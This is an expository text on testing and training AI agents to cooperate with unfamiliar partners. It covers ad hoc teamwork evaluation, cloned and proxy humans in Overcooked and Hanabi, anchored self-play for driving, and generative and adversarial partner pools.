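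In the passing game, it is easy to calculate what such recognition is worth. Suppose an agent with a memory knows from mixed recordings that 90% of people are right-keepers, and that everyone follows their own habit 95% of the time. It meets a new partner, who goes left. The probability that this partner is a left-keeper is now

$$\frac{0.1\times0.95}{0.1\times0.95+0.9\times0.05}\approx 0.68,$$

so the agent should go left next time. If the partner goes left again, the probability rises to 98%. (The agent must not count its own choices as evidence, which was the mistake at the narrow bridge.) For an agent whose recordings contain only right-keepers, the 0.1 in this formula is 0, and the result stays at 0 however often the partner goes left. The agent treats every collision as a right-keeper's slip and keeps right.

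## Ad hoc teamwork as a test of robustness to new partners

A clone that treats every collision as a mistake by a partner who normally keeps right would pass any test in which all the partners keep right. To reveal this flaw, an evaluator needs partners from outside the recorded group. Research on ad hoc teamwork studies how agents cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement or joint training.

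### The challenge and its assumptions

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) challenged researchers to build an agent that works well with teammates it has never met, on tasks to which every team member can contribute. Its first example is a cyclist badly hurt in a park. The bystanders all want to help, but they don't know who has a phone or first-aid training, and they don't all speak the same language. Machines face the same problem when rescue robots from different countries arrive at an earthquake, or when a new program has to work with an old one that nobody can change any more.

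*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions. The agent cannot train with its teammates, or agree with them on roles or signals, before the task begins. It can influence them through its actions, but it cannot change the policies they follow. Everyone shares a goal, although some teammates may have further goals that do not conflict with it. The last assumption excludes partners who gain at the agent's expense, so an imitation-trained agent that does well in ad hoc teamwork may still be easy to exploit.

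The same survey treats zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. Researchers usually test it by pairing agents from separately trained populations. People are not trained this way, so working with them is the more general problem.

Stone and colleagues also specified how to compare two candidate agents. The evaluator needs a set of tasks $D$ and a pool of teammates $A$, and every teammate must be competent. This means that it belongs to at least one team $B$ from the pool whose expected score $s$ reaches a minimum:

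$$\forall a\in A,\ \forall d\in D,\ \exists B\subset A:\quad a\in B\ \text{ and }\ \mathbb E[s(B,d)]\ge s_{\min}.$$

The evaluator repeatedly draws a task and a team that reaches the minimum score, removes one member at random, and lets each candidate take the empty place in turn. The candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool. The candidates know what kinds of teammates the pool contains, but not which ones they will join.

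Under this rule, a left-keeping walker counts as competent if the pool contains another left-keeper, because the two can pass each other. The member who leaves was doing the job well enough, so a candidate that fails in that role has failed at something another agent could do.

If a teammate's behaviour is fixed, the agent should learn that behaviour and play the best response to it, which can involve teaching. Stone and colleagues describe an agent that knows the payouts of three slot machines, while its teammate can use only the two worse ones and always picks whichever has paid best so far. The agent sometimes does better by playing one of the worse machines, because the teammate sees the result and may choose better later.

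### Running a test

The evaluator first chooses partners that were not used in the agent's training. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses 12 trained partners for each test, chosen from 24 candidates in one game and from 60 for each kitchen layout in another. The agent plays five episodes with each partner from each of the two starting positions, for a total of $12\times2\times5=120$ episodes. Swapping positions matters in kitchens where the two cooks have different jobs, because an agent may have learned only one job.

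Partners can differ from the agent to different degrees. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) pairs agents with partners from the same training run, other runs of the same method, other methods, proxy humans (models trained on human play), and real people. It also reports how often the cooks block each other per delivery and the human participants' ratings of how fluently the pair worked. These measures can distinguish two pairs that deliver the same number of soups.

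The evaluator then records the average scores in a cross-play matrix. Suppose two agents are under test in a kitchen where the cooks walk around a central counter. One is a clone of people who walk clockwise. The other is a cautious agent that always lets its partner move first. These made-up figures are points per game with three held-out partners:

| | Fast cook, clockwise | Fast cook, anticlockwise | Slow cook | Mean |
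|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 180 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Cautious agent | 140 | 140 | 30 | 103 |
| Best response | 200 | 200 | 60 | 153 |

To fill the bottom row, the evaluator trains a separate agent with each partner. This row is needed to interpret the others. The clone scores 60 with both the anticlockwise cook and the slow cook, but nobody could score more than 60 with the slow cook, so the clone loses nothing there. With the anticlockwise cook it loses 140 points that another agent would have earned. Dividing each score by the best response's score brings out the difference:

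| | Fast cook, clockwise | Fast cook, anticlockwise | Slow cook | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Cautious agent | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The cautious agent has the higher mean score, but the clone has the higher mean ratio. The mean ratio gives the slow cook as much weight as the fast ones, and the cautious agent achieves only half the score possible with the slow cook. A designer who cares most about the worst case would still prefer the cautious agent, whose lowest ratio is 0.50, compared with 0.30 for the clone.

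*ZSC-Eval* (2023), an evaluation toolkit, calls this kind of comparison Best Response Proximity. It criticizes mean scores because they ignore differences in the partners' abilities and do not show how far an agent falls short of what is achievable. It also recommends reporting the spread across partners, which in this example would reveal the clone's trouble with the anticlockwise cook.

The result also depends on the mix of partners in the pool. If an evaluator using Stone and colleagues' procedure drew the three partners equally often, the cautious agent would win 103 to 100. If half the draws were slow cooks and a quarter were each kind of fast cook, the clone would win 90 to 85.

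A best response is a demanding standard because it is tailored to its partner from the start. Suppose half the walkers in a corridor keep left and half keep right. The best response to each walker always gets past, but no agent that meets a stranger can succeed more than half the time on the first attempt. Some shortfall is unavoidable until the agent has observed its partner. The evaluator also has to find the best response by training, and if training produces only a mediocre policy, the agent under test will look better than it is. When scores can be zero or negative, the difference between the agent's score and the best response's makes more sense than the ratio.

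### Cloned cooks and proxy humans

Carroll and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2019. They recruited people online to play in pairs in five kitchens and discarded incomplete games and those of the weakest pairs, leaving 12 to 17 games per kitchen. For each kitchen, they randomly divided the games into two sets and trained a clone on each set. They used the first clone as a partner for training another agent and the second as a proxy human for testing all the agents.

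Each agent played 100 games with the proxy human. The self-play agents generally scored lowest, followed by the plain clone and then by an agent trained by reinforcement learning with the clone as its partner. The study's "gold standard", an approximate best response to the proxy human, scored far above the plain clone. It still scored less with the proxy human than a pair of self-play agents scored together, because the proxy human's mistakes limited the team. The drop in a self-play agent's score when the proxy human replaced its own copy would therefore have exaggerated how badly the agent coordinated.

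The rule that made a stuck cook take a random action raised the clones' scores somewhat. In a separate experiment with planners, the researchers made the clones always take their most probable action, and agents still got stuck. A planner that used the first clone as its model of the partner did much worse with the proxy human than one that had the correct model, and it often got caught in loops that lasted until the end of the game.

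So the two clones differed enough that a planner failed when it treated one as an exact copy of the other. But replacing one with the other was only a mild change of partner. Both clones learned from people recruited in the same way, who played in the same kitchens with the same controls. If nearly everyone in the recordings had walked clockwise, both clones would have learned to do so. They also had the same kind of network and the same 64 hand-designed inputs, so neither could respond to anything those inputs left out. Carroll and colleagues thought the first clone was very likely closer to the proxy human than to a real person.

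The proxy human was not a good stand-in for a person in two of the kitchens. When paired with copies of themselves, most clones did about as well as an average human in three kitchens but significantly worse in the other two, including Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a soup alone.

In the user study, 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one of three types of agent: a self-play agent, an agent trained within a small population of others, or the agent trained with the clone. The study did not test the plain clone, so it gives no direct evidence of how well a clone works with real people. In some kitchens, though, a person and the clone-trained agent together outscored two people. Imitators rarely do better than their demonstrators, so the clone-trained agent would probably have beaten a plain clone in those kitchens too.

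With real people, the clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and about level with the best of the others in two. Its lead was smaller than with the proxy human. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In one kitchen, the self-play agents kept trying to go through a corner even when someone was standing there, and people learned to keep out of the way. The proxy human had no memory, so it could not learn this.

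Before the analysis, the researchers removed 41 of about 300 games. In many of them, participants were apparently testing the AI by watching it or getting in its way. With all the games included, the clone-trained agent's advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed statistical significance ($p=0.06$). People who obstruct their teammate do not fit the assumption of a shared goal, but a robot working in a public kitchen would encounter such people.

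Researchers still use these recordings. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trains its proxy humans on 70% of the games and a second set of proxies, used for evaluation, on the other 30%. In Forced Coordination, the evaluation proxy learned from three games, so from at most six people. In each of the other kitchens, it learned from five games.

### The Hanabi challenge

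*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) built a test of the same kind from far more data. It uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They work together to build five stacks of cards in ascending order, one for each colour. A player can play a card, discard one, or use a hint to tell a teammate which of their cards have a certain colour or number. The score is the number of cards played correctly, up to 25, but a third mistake ends the game with a score of 0.

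Because hints are scarce, experienced players agree to read more into them than their literal meaning. The recordings come from a website whose players follow the "H-group" conventions, a documented collection of such agreements. They include 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games, in which people scored about 23 on average.

Even with all this data, the clones were fragile. In the two-player game, pairs of identical clones averaged about 19 points and scored 0 in 11–18% of games. In the three-player game, the clones averaged 5 to 7 points and scored 0 in 66–76% of games.

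Dizdarević and colleagues made proxy humans by training the clones further in self-play, with a penalty for departing from human play. The proxies averaged about 23 points in two-player games and 21 in three-player games, and scored 0 in fewer than one game in 200.

A clone's score depends heavily on its teammates. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 points with two copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxy humans. The clone had evidently learned many of the conventions, but it needed teammates who could keep the game close to situations in its training data. An agent that started from the same clone and trained in self-play without the penalty gained much less from the proxies, averaging 3.99 with copies of itself and 6.93 with the proxies.

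The public challenge is deliberately harder. Dizdarević and colleagues released only 3,079 games and trained their example agents on 1,000 games for each number of players. Entrants play 1,000 games with the proxy humans through an online service that hides the proxies so that nobody can train an agent on them. A second, optional part measures how well an agent predicts human moves in unseen games. The table gives the average score with the proxies and the prediction loss (lower is better).

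| Agent | Human games used | Score, 2 players | Loss, 2 players | Score, 3 players | Loss, 3 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.86 | 3.31 | 0.70 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 12.60 | 6.34 | 8.60 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,000 | 19.41 | 10.82 | 11.89 | 29.89 |
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.04 | 1.33 | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | all | 22.59 | 5.00 | 18.80 | 7.53 |
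| Proxy humans with each other | all | 22.76 | 0.54 | 20.86 | 0.62 |

Among the agents limited to the released games, the clone predicts human moves best but is the worst teammate. Using the proxies' own scores as a rough stand-in for the best response's, the clone reaches 9% of the achievable score with two players and 16% with three. Off-belief learning, which trains agents not to rely on arbitrary conventions, reaches 92% with two players without any human data.

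The clone scored 2.12 mainly because it learned too little from 1,000 games. The score doesn't measure the effect of meeting new partners, because the proxies follow the same conventions as the players in the clone's training data. In the two-player game, the clone predicts 46% of human moves correctly, compared with 67% for clones trained on all the games. Many wrong predictions are harmless because several moves are often reasonable, but three bad plays reduce the score to 0, and this happened in at least half the clone's games.

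The challenge therefore mainly tests how well an agent can learn one community's habits from limited data. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that the H-group conventions are a collection of techniques that players mix in different ways, so the proxies are not all alike. But the test includes no group with other conventions, corresponding to the left-keepers in the corridor.

### When the proxy shares the clone's blind spots

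Suppose an engineer trains a clone on recordings of the junction where the partner always yields, then trains a proxy human on other recordings from the same junction, so the proxy always yields too. The clone never crashes in the test, but it still loses 1 point per encounter with real drivers who fail to yield 20% of the time. Neither model's training data includes a partner who fails to yield, so the proxy never produces that situation and the test cannot show that the clone handles it badly.

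Testing a clone with another clone can also make it look worse than it is, because the two may share a weakness. Two clones that block each other in a kitchen may stay stuck, while a person would step aside.

Dizdarević and colleagues found that their proxies play well with the clones they were made from. In the two-player game, the proxies predict 63% of human moves, 3 to 8 percentage points less than the clones do. They give hints about as often as people do and have about as much information about the cards they play. In one game that the researchers annotated move by move, the proxies followed the conventions on 58 of 66 moves. Most of their errors were mix-ups between conventions, which a human player might also make.

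This is good evidence that the proxies play like H-group members when their partners are also H-group members. It doesn't show what they do after a move that no member would make, which a robustness test must measure. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that the proxies can recognise a partner with other conventions because their networks use the history of the game. But the networks learned from a community that shares one set of conventions, and then from play with copies of themselves. Like the walker that has only met right-keepers, they may treat an unfamiliar convention as a series of mistakes. Dizdarević and colleagues call for games between the proxies and real people as the final check.

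An agent's training can also be too similar to the test. The best response to a clone of the full data scores 22.59 with the proxies, almost as much as the proxies score with each other. The clone and the proxies come from the same recordings, so part of the score may reflect familiarity with the habits of clones. The off-belief learning agent never saw the recordings, so its score of 21.04 is more convincing evidence that it can work with strangers. Testing the agents with proxies trained on another community's games would show how much each score depends on the shared recordings.

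### New teammates and new kitchens

If a clone fails in a new kitchen with a new partner, either change could be responsible. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) partly separates the two. It uses a harder version of Overcooked in which each cook sees only the 5×5 squares around it, the recipe can change after every delivery, and delivering the wrong soup loses points. One set of tests introduces new teammates in six familiar kitchens, and another changes both the teammate and the kitchen. No test changes the kitchen alone, and the two sets use different kitchens, so the difference between their scores does not measure how much a new kitchen lowers performance.

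The two main agents are trained by imitation and take a long record of earlier steps as input. Algorithm Distillation learns to predict the actions of a reinforcement learner that is improving over many episodes with one teammate. A model that imitates this whole process should also imitate the improvement. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict an expert's action from a record of play with the teammate. Neither agent updates its network during the test, so it can adapt only by using the record in its input. This is called in-context reinforcement learning.

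Jing and colleagues collected the training data with 80 teammates trained by reinforcement learning, but the test teammates follow four families of hand-written rules. These families range from one that contributes very little on its own to one that can do nearly everything itself.

With new teammates in familiar kitchens, Algorithm Distillation averaged 8.1 points, while the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and an agent that acted at random both averaged 7.4. When the kitchens were also new, the random agent scored highest, with an average of 8.0, compared with 6.9 for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and 2.6 for Algorithm Distillation.

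These averages are a poor measure of the agents, because most of the variation comes from the teammates. In four of the six familiar kitchens, both imitators scored 40 with the most capable teammate and 0 with the least capable one. In those kitchens, the random agent scored between 35 and 40 with the most capable teammate. The table of averages lacks the row of best responses that was added to the slow cook example. That row would show whether a better agent could have scored above 0 with the least capable teammate or above 40 with the most capable one.

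In a fifth kitchen, with the least capable teammate, Algorithm Distillation scored −18.0 and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer −23.4, while the random agent scored 0, as would an agent that did nothing. The imitators probably did worse because they could cook and deliver soups but delivered the wrong ones, whereas an agent that moves at random in that kitchen hardly ever delivers anything.

The best evidence that the agents failed to adapt is that their scores did not rise over 100 episodes with the same teammate. This means little where the score was already 40, but scores also failed to rise where there was room to improve. Larger networks brought modest gains, and longer records of play helped only in some settings. Giving Algorithm Distillation the teammate's actions as an extra input raised its score of −18.0 to −2.2, but lowered its score with some other teammates. An agent trained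 on the same data to maximise reward, instead of to predict actions, averaged 8.3 in familiar kitchens and 3.4 in new ones, so imitation is probably not the only cause.

Other agents with memory have adapted to new partners in Overcooked. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train such agents with partners who differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agents could decide which of the two jobs their partner did. With new partners, the agents delivered more soups than agents without memory or agents trained with a single partner, and they tended to give each partner the job it did faster.

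The new partners in that study were much more like the training partners than those in the benchmark of Jing and colleagues, where the teammates chose their actions by rules that none of the training partners used. The training partners paused for 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps between actions, and the test partners for 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10. An agent that has worked with a pause of 9 steps has a good idea of how to handle a pause of 10. The two studies also differ in what the agents could see and how they learned, so their results are compatible. A claim that an agent adapts to "unseen partners" means little without a description of how those partners differ from the ones in training.

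### Language models that have to agree on terms

None of the cooks or card players in these tests can talk freely. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, studied partners who can. They gave two language models a map of the same 6×6 maze, with about half the squares hidden on each copy. Together the two maps showed everything. The models had to agree on every move, in whatever words they liked, within 50 turns. Another model then read the conversation and extracted the route. If the shortest path has length $a$ and the last valid position on the agreed route is $b$ steps from the goal, the score is

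$$\frac{a-b}{a},$$

so a solved maze scores 1.

The researchers first had each of 32 models solve mazes alone, once with the full map and once with the two partial maps. The second version gives one model all the information a pair would have. Like a best response, it indicates what the pair could achieve if working together didn't lower performance. Nearly all the models scored significantly lower when they worked with a copy of themselves than when they worked alone.

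Pairing with a copy was the easy case for the agents in the earlier examples, because both had the same habits. A language model can use many conventions and may use a different one in each conversation. In one exchange between two copies of Grok-3, the first gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in both systems, so the misunderstanding was not immediately apparent.

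Davidson and colleagues then paired some of the models with each other. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 wrote first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 opened a conversation with a copy of itself, it defined a coordinate system, stated where the start was and asked for the missing information. When GPT-4.1-mini opened, o3 partly adopted its less precise style. Testing only one order would have given a misleading result.

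Two weaker models also scored substantially higher when o3 wrote only the opening message of their conversation. Bringing o3 in later helped less, so much of the weaker models' difficulty seems to be in agreeing on terms at the start.

Stating the conventions in advance helps only sometimes. Dizdarević and colleagues tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 with their Hanabi proxies, though in only 100 games. A written description of the H-group conventions raised the model's average score from 5.43 to 9.91 in two-player games, but only from 14.38 to 14.62 in three-player games.

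Some mixed pairs, including GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, did worse than either model did with a copy of itself. One would expect this if models from different companies have different habits, but it does not show that imitation is the cause. Language models first learn to predict human text, which is a form of imitation, but their developers then train them further, often with human feedback and reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues compared finished models and did not vary their training. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current ones.

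The study's most relevant finding on the effect of imitation concerns distilled models, which are trained to reproduce a larger model's outputs. Their performance dropped especially sharply when they had to collaborate. Grok-3-mini, a small model that its developer reportedly did not distil, collaborated well. But the models also differ in size, company and the rest of their training. To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would have to train two models of the same size, only one of them by distillation, and compare how much each model's performance drops when working with a partner.

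## Training methods that prepare an imitator for new partners

An agent trained purely by imitation learns only from the situations its demonstrators met with their own partners. Engineers can widen this experience by letting the agent practise in simulation, using a clone of human behaviour to keep it close to human habits. They can also give it many different practice partners, or collect the demonstrations among partners who make mistakes.

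### Self-play near an anchor policy

Self-play, in which an agent practices with copies of itself, teaches the agent to recover from its own errors but can also lead to conventions that people do not share. Researchers met this problem in no-press Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory without talking to each other. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), self-play made one earlier agent stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated humans.

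One method keeps the agent close to an anchor policy, a clone of human behaviour, with a penalty that grows as the two policies diverge. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added such a penalty to search, in which a program looks ahead before it chooses a move. In chess and Go, the resulting agent predicted human moves better than imitation alone and played better. In no-press Diplomacy, it predicted human moves as well as imitation did and was substantially stronger.

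The 2024 driving study whose plain clone had a collision rate of about 14% applied the idea to traffic, and NOMAD later used it to adapt a Boston driving policy to Singapore. A slow simulator limited the 2024 study to 140 million steps of practice in 200 scenes. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) ran 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

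They first train the anchor $\tau$ by behavioural cloning and freeze it. They then train a new policy $\pi_\theta$ from scratch in self-play, minimising

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{o\sim\rho_{\pi_\theta}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the loss from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This loss falls as the policy earns more reward. In the second term, $o$ is what a car observes, $\rho_{\pi_\theta}$ is how often each observation occurs when the new policy drives, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

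The divergence can be written as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\sum_a\tau(a\mid o)\log\tau(a\mid o)-\sum_a\tau(a\mid o)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o).$$

Only the last sum depends on the new policy, and it is the behavioural cloning objective with the anchor's probabilities in place of the demonstrator's recorded action. The penalty uses the observations that the new policy meets, so it also applies after the policy's own errors and after other cars' reactions to them. If it covered only recorded observations, as the cloning term in observationally augmented self-play does, the policy could match the anchor there and still drive strangely in situations that the recordings lack. This method resembles DAgger, except that the anchor supplies the labels instead of an expert.

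The anchor is a poor substitute for an expert in situations unlike those in its training recordings. At the junction where the recorded partner always yields, a cloned anchor has no example of braking and may well favor driving on. The reward then has to correct this error. Self-play makes that possible because the policies start out almost random, so the other car will often fail to yield early in training.

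The passing game shows what the penalty does to a convention. Suppose the anchor keeps right 90% of the time, and the agent and its copy both keep right with probability $p$. Reward pushes $p$ up if it is above one half and down if it is below, so without a penalty an agent that starts by tossing a coin could end up on either side. The penalty adds a push towards the anchor, and $p$ stops changing when the two balance:

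$$(2p-1)+\lambda\left(\frac{0.9}{p}-\frac{0.1}{1-p}\right)=0 .$$

With a penalty weight of $\lambda=0.075$, the value used in the driving study, an agent that starts at $p=0.5$ settles at about 0.993. Two copies of it then collide in 1.4% of encounters, compared with 18% for two plain clones. But at this $\lambda$, an agent that starts below about 0.43 still ends up keeping mostly to the left instead of to the recorded side. Only a $\lambda$ above about 0.15 prevents this.

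Anchored self-play makes an agent more reliable within the recorded convention but doesn't help it with a different one. With a partner who always keeps left, the agent fails 99.3% of the time, compared with 90% for the clone.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues took their scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each scene lasts nine seconds and contains up to 32 road users. Each simulated road user's destination is the place where its human counterpart ended up. The reward is +1 for arriving and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. They trained the anchor on only 30 minutes of human driving, all from the vehicle that collected the data, across 200 scenes.

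They tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes where the other road users replayed their recorded movements. They counted a collision as the agent's fault if the agent was moving towards a vehicle ahead of it. They compared the policies with SMART, the traffic-generating imitation model that several planners described earlier rely on. All figures in the table are percentages. The last column comes from a separate test in which one policy drove every road user.

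| Policy | Human driving copied | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived without incident | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 96.7 | 1.0 |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 94.1 | 1.0 |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 96.8 | 0.2 |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 97.6 | 0.0 |
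| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 37.9 | 9.5 |
| SMART | 52 days (full Waymo set) | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 65.4 | 6.1 |

With 30 minutes of human data, the anchor cut the at-fault collision rate from 2.1% to 0.7%. The imitation model trained on the full Waymo set had a rate of 1.6%. But the overall success rate hardly changed, because the anchored policy left the road more often.

The anchor affected the style of driving more than its competence. On its own, the 30-minute clone arrived without incident in only 37% of scenes, so the policy must have learned most of its skill from practice. Drivers trained by self-play alone drove through narrow gaps and finished an episode in 38 steps on average. Anchored drivers took 64 steps, kept longer distances and yielded more at junctions. Their crashes were also less violent, with the share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's velocity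 by more than 15 miles per hour falling from 23.3% to 2.0%.

The 30 minutes includes only the driving that the anchor was trained to imitate. Self-play also used the maps, starting positions and destinations from 50,000 recorded scenes. When self-play used the same anchor but only ten scenes, the policy's at-fault collision rate was 14%.

A more serious limitation is that replayed humans do not react, so an agent that stays close to the original driver's path and pace will avoid most of them without coordinating. The anchor reduced the agent's average distance from where the human driver was at the same moment from 14.1 to 5.9 metres, which probably explains part of its advantage. In another of the paper's experiments, policies trained only against replayed traffic had the fewest at-fault collisions with it (0.2–0.3%) but did worse among copies of themselves (0.8–1.2%). An agent can therefore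 have a very low collision rate with replayed humans without ever having trained with a partner who reacts.

Cornelisse and colleagues ran one test with reactive traffic. They used the 200 scenes in which the car's recorded path crossed other paths most often, controlled the other vehicles with the Intelligent Driver Model, and ran each scene ten times. The anchored policy had an at-fault collision rate of 2.8%, against 3.8% for self-play alone. This difference, about 56 collisions against 76 in 2,000 runs each, could be due to chance. The anchored policy arrived without incident in 89.0% of runs and the self-play policy in 89.3%. When the other vehicles replayed recorded human driving in the same scenes, the anchored policy's advantage was clearer, with at-fault collision rates of 2.6% and 4.9%.

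More human data did not steadily improve results in reactive traffic either. An anchor trained on three hours of driving gave an at-fault rate of 3.6%, and one trained on 30 hours gave 2.2%. This test did not include SMART. The two methods were compared with reactive partners only in the runs among copies, where anchored self-play with 30 minutes of human data had a collision rate of 0.2%, against 6.1% for SMART trained on the full Waymo set. However, each policy in those runs met only drivers that behaved as it did, and the rule-based cars are a limited substitute for people.

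### A larger anchor

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stronger anchor, a version of SMART with additional closed-loop training. The anchor receives the positions of all road users, while the policy being trained receives only what lies within 50 metres of its own car. Training rewards the policy for actions to which the anchor assigns high probability and applies a divergence penalty in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\tau)$.

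The direction of the divergence matters if the recordings mix conventions. Suppose again that the anchor keeps right 90% of the time. For a policy that always keeps right, the divergence that Chang and colleagues use in SPACeR gives a penalty of only $\log(1/0.9)\approx0.11$. The divergence in the equation above gives an infinite penalty, because the policy never does something the anchor does 10% of the time. The SPACeR version therefore lets a policy settle on one of several human conventions, while the other version makes it keep some probability on each.

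The evaluation used Waymo's realism score, which compares the speeds, spacing and road positions of simulated traffic with those of recorded traffic. Plain self-play scored 0.710, self-play with a small clone as its anchor scored 0.716, and SPACeR scored 0.741. The best imitation model scored 0.766, but SPACeR's policy is about 50 times smaller and ran roughly ten times as many scenes per second.

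The quality of the anchor mattered surprisingly little. Training with a weak reference model that scored 0.636 still produced a policy that scored 0.732. Nearly all of the improvement came from the penalty. Adding only the penalty to the basic task reward raised the score from 0.70 to 0.73, while adding only the reward for probable actions lowered it slightly, to 0.69.

A realism score measures how closely a policy's behavior matches that of the recorded population, so it does not show how the policy would cope with anyone else. Chang and colleagues also used their agents as traffic for testing 38 planners. The planners' scores in this traffic correlated less with their scores in replayed traffic than their scores in traffic from the best imitation model did. The researchers take this as a sign that their agents react more. That is plausible, and their videos show agents avoiding collisions,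 but unrealistic traffic could also lower the correlation.

### Partners drawn from a generative model

An agent in anchored self-play has only its own copies for company. To prepare it for strangers, an engineer can describe each possible partner by a variable $z$, which stands for style, skill or speed, and train the agent to maximise its average score over many partners:

$$\max_{\mu}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim p(z)}\big[J(\mu,\nu_z)\big].$$

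If half the partners in the corridor keep left and the agent can remember earlier encounters, it can learn from this objective to try one side and switch if that fails. The hard part is finding a distribution $p(z)$ that represents the people the agent will meet.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, learn the distribution from recorded games. Their method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. An encoder reads one player's part in a game $h$ and compresses it into a short list of numbers, $z$. A decoder then predicts each of that player's actions $a_t$ from $z$ and from the game so far, $h_{<t}$. Training maximises

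$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q(z\mid h)}\Big[\sum_t\log p(a_t\mid z,h_{<t})\Big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid h)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The sum is behavioural cloning with a label for the player's style. The penalty keeps the styles close to a standard normal distribution, so that a randomly drawn $z$ also gives a usable partner. Some of these partners have styles between those of the recorded players. A single clone of all the players would blend their habits, as happened with the walkers who moved half a metre to either side.

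The agent then trains by reinforcement learning in the cooking game Overcooked, with a newly drawn partner in every episode. The recorded games can come from people or from populations of simulated cooks. One such population contains self-play agents saved at different stages of training, so their skill varies. In the GAMMA-HA version, Liang and colleagues first train the model on games played by simulated cooks, then adjust it with a small number of human games and centre the draws of $z$ on the human players.

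Eighty people who had not contributed to the training data played one-minute games with nine kinds of agent in two complicated kitchens, one of which offers a choice between onion and tomato soup. In that kitchen, agents trained directly with the best simulated population scored 64, and agents trained with a generative model of the same population scored 88. GAMMA-HA did best in both kitchens, beating the strongest rival method by 60% in one and 43% in the other. When human recordings were the only data, replacing a cloned partner with a generative model raised the score in only one of the two kitchens.

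These results are stronger evidence than tests with proxy humans, because real people can respond to an agent in ways that no recording contains. Several participants also noticed the agents adapting. One started leaving onions on the counter to save time and reported that the agent then did the same.

A generative model can produce partners that fall between known ones, but there is no reason to expect it to supply a convention missing from its data. In the soup kitchen, for example, one simulated population contained no cook who ever used tomatoes. The generative model of that population produced no such cook either, and the agents trained with it did badly with people.

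### Partners chosen to expose weaknesses

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) uses no recordings of partners and instead searches for teammates that the agent handles badly. In each round, the algorithm first holds the agent fixed and trains a new teammate together with that teammate's best response, rewarding the teammate for widening the gap between the best response's score and the agent's. It then adds the teammate to a pool and trains the agent with teammates drawn at random from the whole pool, so that the agent does not forget how to work with earlier ones.

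A teammate could widen the gap by being nearly useless, so the algorithm also rewards it for competence. Let $V$ be the teammate's score with its best response and $C$ its score with the agent. The teammate maximises $(V-C)+\lambda V$. It must do at least as well on this measure as the most competent possible teammate, whose score is $V_{\max}$ and whose gap is at least zero. So $(V-C)+\lambda V\ge\lambda V_{\max}$, and since $C$ cannot fall below some minimum $C_{\min}$,

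$$V\ge\frac{\lambda V_{\max}+C_{\min}}{1+\lambda}.$$

If the best possible score is 200 and the worst is 0, a weight of $\lambda=1$ guarantees a teammate that can reach 100 with the right partner.

A cook could still work well with its best response but stop for good as soon as it reached a situation that only the agent gets into. Its score $V$ would stay high because the best response never triggers the stop, but the agent would learn nothing from the cook. ROTATE prevents this by measuring the gap and the competence from situations throughout the game, including those that the agent brings about. In a small matching game with an action that ends play and deducts a point, teammates trained without this change were almost certain to choose that action in more than a third of situations, while those trained with it almost never did.

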